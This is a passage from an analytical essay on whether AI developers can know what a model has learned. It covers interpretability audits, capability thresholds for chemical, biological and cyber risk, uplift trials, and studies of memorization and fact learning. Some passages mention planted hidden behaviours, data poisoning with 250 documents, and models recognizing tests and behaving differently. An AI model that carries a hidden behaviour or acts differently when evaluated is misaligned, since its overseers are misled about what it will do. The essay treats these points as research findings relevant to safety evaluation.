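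Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which shows what fine-tuning changed. It can't show what a model learned in pretraining, because the only earlier version has random weights.

In these experiments, researchers had usually planted something for the tool to find. A hospital auditing an ordinary model needs to know how often such a tool misses patient records the model has learned, and success at finding planted behaviours is only weak evidence of how often that happens.

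### A topic is not a recipe

The biological weapons feature in Sonnet responded to passages about, for example, how hard such agents are to detect. Its label would fit equally well whether a model had learned about these weapons only from newspapers or had memorized a working protocol. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such features, since a model can represent lying without lying. Someone would still have to test Sonnet to find out what it had learned about weapons. Tracing a concept's training data, as Kowal and colleagues did, has the same limit if the concept is only a topic.

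Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. An auditor searching the labels for hacking tools could easily miss this neuron.

Some skills leave a recognizable trace. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on computer functions that add numbers, even when a function did so only by calling another one. When they strengthened the feature, the model treated a multiplication as an addition and gave 3 as the product of 1 and 2. But the feature doesn't indicate how large a sum the model can do correctly. Templeton and colleagues also suspect many features are spread over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer can't fully capture them. A cataloguer could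 at best have identified features for the mathematics used in the proof that PSI's system found.

Supporters can fairly reply that no other method is as good at finding things nobody asked about. The autoencoder produced a feature for internal conflict although nobody had designed it to find one, and Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active when the model claimed to forget. Software can also run billions of ordinary web pages through a model and record which features respond, so nobody has to write questions. This weakens the objection from availability bias, at least for common concepts.

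Reading a model's activations with a dictionary of learned features helps much less with rare facts than with common ones. A patient's address may not affect the activations until some text leads the model to recall it, and even then the dictionary probably has no feature for it. Reading the weights directly would avoid the need for a prompt, but so far researchers are much better at labelling the individual parts than at listing the facts those parts produce together.

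The largest research teams have also turned to other goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts, but according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and investigating its causes. Lindsey cites the urgency of these problems as a reason for the change, and does not argue that a complete account of a model is impossible.

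## The case that safety needs limits on danger, not a list

A government worried about nerve agents needs only an upper bound on how much a model could help someone make them, not an account of what it has learned about cookery or tax law. Supporters of this approach can accept that a complete inventory is impossible and still argue that safety doesn't require one.

### From a threat to a threshold

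Developers who work this way usually set out their procedure in a written safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The details differ, but the reasoning has five steps:

1. Name a threat, such as a small group making and releasing a known chemical weapon.
2. Work out what the group would have to do, and which parts are hard without expert help.
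3. Set a threshold, meaning the amount of help with those parts that would make the danger unacceptable.
4. Test how much help the model gives, preferably with a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.
5. Add safeguards or delay the release if the model reaches the threshold, or if the tests can't rule that out.

An inventory fails if it leaves out one item, but a bound can rest on one missing ability, because a weapon works only if every step does. Suppose a plot has five independent steps, and a group using a model would succeed at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. The chance that the whole plot succeeds is

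0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 3%

Even if the model made the first four steps certain, the overall chance would rise only to 5%. Testers can therefore concentrate on the fifth step and ignore most of what the model knows. But the bound depends heavily on that step. If a new model raised the fifth step to 90%, like the other four, the overall chance would jump to 59%.

This reasoning works for harms that require a lot of skill. It helps a hospital much less, because revealing a patient's address takes only one memorized fact, with no difficult step where the attempt would fail.

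### What a pharmacist can't do

People routinely rely on limits to the harm others can do. A hospital hires a pharmacist without a list of everything the pharmacist knows. A town doesn't question its residents to make sure that none of them can build a nerve agent, because building one takes years of training and a laboratory, and few people have both.

The comparison with a pharmacist is weaker than it looks. A pharmacist's exams show that the pharmacist can do certain things. Judgments about what the pharmacist can't do rest on general experience of how people learn. Someone who can't balance a chemical equation almost certainly can't design a new molecule, so failing the easy task is good evidence that they would fail the hard one.

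Models don't follow this pattern reliably. Bengio and colleagues describe their abilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. A developer therefore has to test for the dangerous ability itself. A mistake also has larger consequences, because a model can advise millions of people, while a pharmacist with a rare and dangerous skill can advise only a few.

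### Two thresholds for weapons

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran and the conclusions it drew. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes these thresholds, shortened here:

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can | Judgement on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Uncertain, so treated as crossed |
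| CB-2, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Not crossed |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI | Not crossed |

Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. The main practical advantage of a threshold is that a company can decide what to do without knowing exactly what a model can do.

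For CB-2, specialists in biology and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4. Reviewers found that some doses and yields were guesses, and that some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten when scaled up. The model also kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

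Another exercise in the same card gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with doctorates, working in teams with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The result is relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce specialists, although the teams were planning to protect crops rather than to make a weapon.

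In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November 2026 the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results at length, and they were higher than before. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

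Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards regularly, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. The definition of CB-2 contains no number, so outsiders can't check the decision against the scores. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. The example of the five-step plot supports this doubt, because scores that rise gradually give little warning of when a model, or someone using it, will overcome the one weakness on which the bound depends.

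### 153 novices in a laboratory

Ratings by experts are an indirect measure of danger. A more direct one is to give people a model and see what they manage to do in a laboratory. The largest public trial of this kind is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (This is Shen Zhou Hong. A different Hong led the count of résumés in an image dataset.)

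The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

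The main measure was completing three tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). The group with models did reach later stages of most tasks. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Completing the whole sequence was far harder than completing its easiest part, as one would expect from the argument about bottlenecks.

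A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't set a bound. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range supports an upper bound of about 2.6 times as likely, for novices with four hours' training in using language models.

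The result is useful, but the models are now several generations old, and someone planning an attack might be more skilled or persistent than the average volunteer. Two in five of the volunteers with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, which exaggerated how much the models would help novices. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the "evaluation gap", where performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They warn that tests can also miss a dangerous ability, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently. They add that before a model is released, no established mechanism exists for checking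 its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Dangers that nobody has named

All of this testing begins with a list of threats. That list is much shorter than a list of everything a model knows, but it has the same weakness, because nobody sets a threshold or designs a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Bengio and colleagues write that benchmarks fail to capture risks from using models in new fields and for new tasks. Red-teaming, in which people search for faults as an attacker would, is more flexible but can still miss whole classes of risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little time or access.

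Developers know that their arguments depend on this. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. One of the argument's eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

A recent discovery shows how hard it is to judge whether such a list is good enough. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

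On one reading, the system worked. Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, partly to give defenders time. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and brought forward their own systems' switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. It was enough for somebody to name the general threat, that a model might break widely used cryptography, and test for it. The testers didn't need to know of any particular weakness beforehand.

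On the other reading, the discovery shows how little anyone can know in advance. No earlier list of either model's knowledge could have contained these weaknesses, just as no list could have contained PSI's proof. A test made only of known attacks would have missed them too, so a developer who relied on it could have set a bound that was far too low.

The first reading is right about cryptography, and the discovery is good evidence that bounds are more practical than inventories. But it is almost no evidence about fields that nobody tests, because nobody would have announced a similar ability there. Cryptography is also unusually well suited to testing, because its experts have always judged systems by trying to break them and can usually verify a successful attack. Few people openly try to break the world's food supply or financial system, and nobody could do so safely.

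Bounds can also go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. The announcement about cryptography came less than three months later. The two statements may well be consistent, since the companies haven't identified the models involved or given exact dates. But a government that relied on the system card would have had little time to prepare for the announcement.

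### Limits that don't depend on the topic

Supporters of bounds say one way to address unnamed dangers is to limit a model's general ability. If a model can't carry out a long research project in any field, it can't do so in a field that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to this idea.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release (METR, 2026). METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based this judgment on access to the model and information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary.

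A broad limit is hard to measure precisely. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. He thinks Mythos 5.2 should have counted as crossing this threshold. The estimate was too uncertain and too close to the limit to settle the argument.

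A broad limit may also be set at the wrong level. Since a model's abilities are uneven, it could fall well short of automating research in general and still be dangerous in one field. A limit low enough to exclude every such case would probably rule out most of what people want models for.

The other reply is to use safeguards that work whatever the danger turns out to be. Many current safeguards depend on the topic. For example, when a user asked Fable 5 about certain biology topics, the system switched to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut these switches by about 85% in August 2026 because they were interrupting ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. A filter that covered every conceivable topic would interrupt people far more often.

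Bengio and colleagues describe other measures that need no list of topics: releasing a model in stages, checking who its users are, watching how they use it, and controlling the materials an attacker would need. They say such measures can reduce some unexpected risks, and they recommend several layers, so that one can stop what another misses. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss only 0.1%. But if every layer looks for the same named dangers, an unnamed one could pass through all three.

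Current practice mixes the two approaches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting gives the company some control over who can use the model's most dangerous known abilities, but an unknown ability in another field would be available to every Fable user from the first day. The company could still withdraw the model or add a safeguard once somebody noticed. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't do this for copies people already have.

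## Does being in the data mean being learned?

Suppose documentation, audits and search all worked perfectly, and a developer could list everything stated in the training documents. The list would be an accurate inventory of what the model learned only if it had learned everything on the list and nothing else. Experiments have found that models fail to learn much of what is stated in their data, and that they learn some things no training document states.

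### How often a fact appears

A model is more likely to know a fact when more of its training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and, for each one, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

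People who answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on those about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting from C4 every document that matched a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and training a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions with few. The document counts are rough. Of 300 matching documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

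Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. Newer results make this look too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and having it finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first.

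Frequency still matters for these models, but mainly for recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Even the least visited of these pages are probably far more prominent than a patient's address on an obscure forum.

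### Small gains that fade

A single document changes a model only slightly, and later training erodes the change. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training two of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the ordinary training data. In most runs, the model met each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each encounter, the probability it gave to the right words jumped, then fell partway back, so the gains added up.

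After the last encounter, the loss followed a simple rule:

share of the gain lost between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ ≈ *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Varied wording slowed forgetting a little in the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle stage of its training, where *a* for word-for-word memory was 0.21 when the wording varied and 0.25 when the passage was identical each time.

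Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs before the model loses what it gained from the previous encounter. If the intervals are too long, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. The researchers call the longest workable interval the learnability threshold, which they inferred by extrapolating the forgetting curves. If they are right, predicting what a model has learned requires knowing when it processed each document, as well as which documents were in the data.

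### Stored but out of reach

A model may be unable to use a fact even if it can recite it. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, similar to those they later used to measure storage capacity. After hundreds of passes, the models could predict the details almost perfectly while reading a biography. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

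| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, details in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |
| One per person, with the questions and answers mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

With one biography per person, larger models and more repetition did not help. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in the text. A probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on this date and studied at this university works at Meta", so it could not recall the employer from the person's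 name alone. With varied biographies, the probes could identify every detail right after the person's name.

Today's large models seem able to recall Wikipedia facts even when a question isn't worded like Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues asked each question both in words close to Wikipedia's and in a more natural form, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. One reason may be that facts on Wikipedia also appear across the web in different wording. Another may be that developers now add questions and answers to the training data before pretraining ends, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

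Neither reason applies to a patient record that leaked once, even if the web contains many identical copies. Someone who already has the first half of the record might get a model to produce the second half, even though a hospital that asks the model about the patient by name learns nothing.

### The reversal curse

Models also have trouble reversing a fact they learned in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts in this form, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question contained the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when the question contained the name. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. This problem applies to facts learned in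 training, but a model can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on forward facts must fail on the reverse questions. Forward and reverse facts occupy separate blocks in a table of weights, and training on the forward facts leaves the reverse block at zero, so the right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than a wrong one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more data does not automatically help, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. They propose training on every text a second time with the word order reversed and names left intact.

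After such remedies, a model may still store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models after two kinds of training that reduce the problem, and its results fitted separate storage better than a single shared entry. If so, a catalogue of what the model has learned would have to list both directions.

The newest models do much better. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse, and reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues found that the reverse form was no harder on multiple-choice questions, and they conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but have difficulty retrieving it. Another explanation is that many Wikipedia facts appear on the web in both directions, so these results don't show how a model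 handles a fact that appears in its training data in only one direction.

### From 75 repetitions to 100

The amount a model learns can also jump. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mix. One set had 1.28 million biographies of about 100 tokens each, or about 128 million tokens in total. They trained a model with 410 million weights on 32 billion tokens of the mix.

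With biographies at 30% of the mix, the model processed 9.6 billion tokens of them. The full set of biographies is 128 million tokens, so each one appeared 75 times, and the model could recall almost none of the details. At 40%, each biography appeared 100 times, a third more, and the model recalled about 80% of the details, which amounts to several million facts.

The number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation, because longer runs with a lower share failed.

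| Weights in model | Share of biographies in the mix | Tokens in training run | Times each biography appeared | Details recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 30% | 32 billion | 75 | Near zero |
| 410 million | 40% | 32 billion | 100 | About 80% |
| 410 million | 20% | 128 billion | 200 | Near zero |
| 70 million | 20% | 512 billion | About 3,000 | Near zero |

The last row comes from a smaller set of 320,000 biographies.

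Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to a knapsack with limited room, which training fills with whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose one more bit of storage for the general patterns of web text would reduce the total loss by one bit every 10 million tokens. A fact that takes 10 bits to store reduces the loss by 10 bits each time it comes up. If it comes up once every 20 million tokens, each bit of storage saves only half a bit every 10 million tokens, so the general patterns are a better use of the space. Because the biographies are all equally frequent, they all become worth storing at about the same time, when their frequency rises above once every 10 million tokens.

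In a larger model, the most useful general patterns already have a place, so extra space for them saves less and rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts

lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact ∝ 1/*M*^(α + 1)

where *M* is the model's size and α describes how fast its loss on web text falls as it grows. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the exponent came out at about 1.15, compared with a prediction of 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Results for three families of open models on real questions from Wikidata showed a similar pattern, with fame on Wikipedia standing in for frequency.

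The theory implies that deleting facts can increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues found a mix from which the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographical details. When they kept 56% of the biographies but gave them the same total space in the mix, the model recalled about 40% of the details. When they kept 62.5%, it again recalled almost nothing. A cataloguer comparing the full dataset with the 56% version would naturally expect the model to learn more from the full one.

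Real corpora should produce fewer sudden jumps, because their facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different points. The shares of training data tested in these experiments were also far higher than any one subject's share of a normal corpus, and the largest model had 6.9 billion weights. Larger models lower the threshold, but there is no sign that they remove it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts, and the version with 27 billion had failed to store 23%. Thresholds are also a problem for developers who choose their data mix by training tiny models, since a large model may learn a great deal about a subject from data that teaches a tiny model nothing.

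### Word-for-word memory

Memorized passages are easier to measure than facts because there is only one right continuation. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They found three regularities in the GPT-Neo family, which has up to 6 billion weights:

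- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in weights added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model completed, in a sample with many repeated texts.
- **Repetition.** The share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.
- **Context.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of these passages. Some were easy enough to guess, since a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had trained on different data, completed about 6%. A short prompt can also miss text that a longer one brings out. Carlini and colleagues conclude that auditors probably need the training data itself to write adequate prompts. Searching the data and questioning the model are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

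These regularities held up in 2025, although in models that were small by commercial standards. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights needed about 64 exposures to a text to reproduce much of it, and that larger models needed fewer. The straight-line trend with model size can't continue forever, since no model can complete more than 100% of the passages.

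### Hubble

Comparing frequent texts with rare ones in an existing corpus can mislead, because frequent texts may also be simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted the assigned book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the training data for one model in each pair. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

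Wei and colleagues inserted thousands of unrelated texts into training data and found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the model when the corpus was larger. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model regardless of corpus size. Both results may be right, because the poisoning documents all taught one simple behavior.

Timing also affected memorization. The finished model had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorized more than usual when the insertions came only in the last quarter. This supports Chang and colleagues' account of forgetting. However, the timing tests used models with 1 billion weights, and larger models may forget more slowly. In the main experiment, models with 8 billion weights memorized texts from fewer copies than models with 1 billion did.

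The results for biographies are the most relevant to a hospital. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing personal detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained enough of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Results also varied by kind of detail, such as email address or occupation. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may memorize one fact from a document but not another.

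The results also depended on how the researchers posed the question. When they gave the model a username from an inserted chat and ten descriptions of people, it chose the right description hardly more often than by chance. When they gave it a description and ten usernames, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies. An auditor who tried only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about who these users were.

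### Facts that no document states

Models can recite deleted passages when near-copies remain in the data, but they can also learn facts that the data never stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between well-known cities and places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the statements included this information, and all the well-known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question. When asked which city a code stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

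The models probably worked this out during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt.

In another task, each training example showed a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Yet models trained on the 80% coin generally gave a higher probability to "80%" when asked about it. The researchers used these probabilities to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A search of that dataset would find no statement of the bias, and deleting any one flip would make almost no difference.

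Models also learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could then write down the functions and even invert them. The inversion seems to conflict with the reversal curse, but Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could use what they already knew about inverting functions. The models had no such knowledge to help them identify the composer of "Abyssal Melodies".

The task in these experiments was much easier than the one a government would worry about. The researchers built datasets full of hints, whereas hints about a nerve agent would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. The models also did poorly when they had to identify an unnamed mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences a real danger would require.

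Larger models may be better at this, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Later studies have mostly found new kinds of inference. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), one group trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models learn more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable, so the effect of a document can depend on documents elsewhere in the corpus. Small fragments of text can also teach a model more than they seem to contain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from stray fragments in English documents. These findings don't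 establish how often a large model infers a dangerous fact from ordinary web text.

### Averages and single items

A developer with good records of the data can predict averages fairly well. Suppose 1,000 facts each appear in about ten documents, and the model has a 25% chance of knowing each one, in line with BLOOM's results. If the outcomes are independent, the model will very probably know between 223 and 277 of them. But the best guess for any one of these facts is that the model doesn't know it, and that guess will be wrong a quarter of the time. Accounting for wording, timing and model size would improve the guesses, but Hubble suggests that a model can learn one detail from a biography and not another. A developer who finds no document stating a fact also can't safely assume that the model doesn't know it.

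Repeating the Hubble experiment while training a leading commercial model would settle more. The developer would insert invented facts into the training data and randomly vary how often, when and in how many wordings each appeared. For some facts, the data would contain only scattered hints. Before testing the model, researchers would predict from the data records alone which facts it had learned. They would then try to get the model to state each fact, using long prompts, time to reason and further training. The insertions would hardly affect the model, since the 80 million tokens that Wei and colleagues added would be about 0.0005% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

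A hospital would care most about facts that appeared only once. If researchers inserted 3,000 invented facts once each and could not get the model to produce any of them, they could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that it had learned less than 0.1% of such facts. That limit would apply to real patient records only if the invented facts closely resembled them. The forecasts about hints would be harder to rely on, because the researchers would know which conclusion each set of inserted hints supported, but nobody knows this for the hints already on the web.

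## Languages and skills nobody set out to teach

The experiments with invented facts and hidden cities used data that researchers controlled. Researchers can run a similar test on real web text using languages, because software can find foreign words in a corpus and standard tests measure how well a model translates. Translation is therefore the best-measured ability that developers did not plan for.

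### French in an English corpus

When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, it removed non-English web pages from the training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues tested whether the model could translate French anyway (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). They showed it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and a French translation. Then they gave it a new sentence followed by an equals sign and took the text it produced next as the translation.

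GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match those of a human one. GPT-2's English-to-French score was slightly worse than the score from replacing each word with its entry in a bilingual word list. Its French-to-English score was better than those of several systems designed to learn translation without example translations, though the best such system scored 33.5.

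The result surprised Radford and colleagues, so they ran a language detector over the corpus. It found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. That is roughly 1.7 million words, enough to fill twenty novels, but only about 1/500 of the French that such translation systems usually trained on. Some of it appeared next to its own translation, as in a quoted remark that "perfume" sounds somewhat better as "parfum".

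Other English corpora also contain foreign text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language detector on six of them line by line and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. The detector made mistakes, and in one collection of stories about a quarter of the lines it flagged were in English.

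Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested models trained on such corpora. T5, an English model, labelled parts of speech in German and Portuguese better than a model trained deliberately on many languages. For RoBERTa, another English model, performance in a language correlated with the amount of that language in the training text, and more weakly with the language's similarity to English. These correlations don't establish that the stray text caused the ability. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggested testing this by retraining the models on purely English text, but doubted that anyone could produce such a corpus at scale.

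### Thirty million accidental translations

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. They used software to label the language of each token and pick out every passage of up to 2,048 tokens that contained both a run of English and a run of one of 44 other languages. These passages made up 1.4% of the total.

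The researchers read 100 of the English-French passages. Twenty contained ordinary translations, and another 20 contained looser equivalents such as summaries. In 55, the English and French did not correspond, for example because a bibliography cited French titles or a web page combined unrelated texts. The other five were detection errors.

Next, software turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and matched sentences whose numbers were close. This found over 30 million translated pairs, including some for each of the 44 languages, in only 0.34% of the passages. PaLM's developers had not deliberately included any of these pairs.

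Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without this text to measure its effect. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

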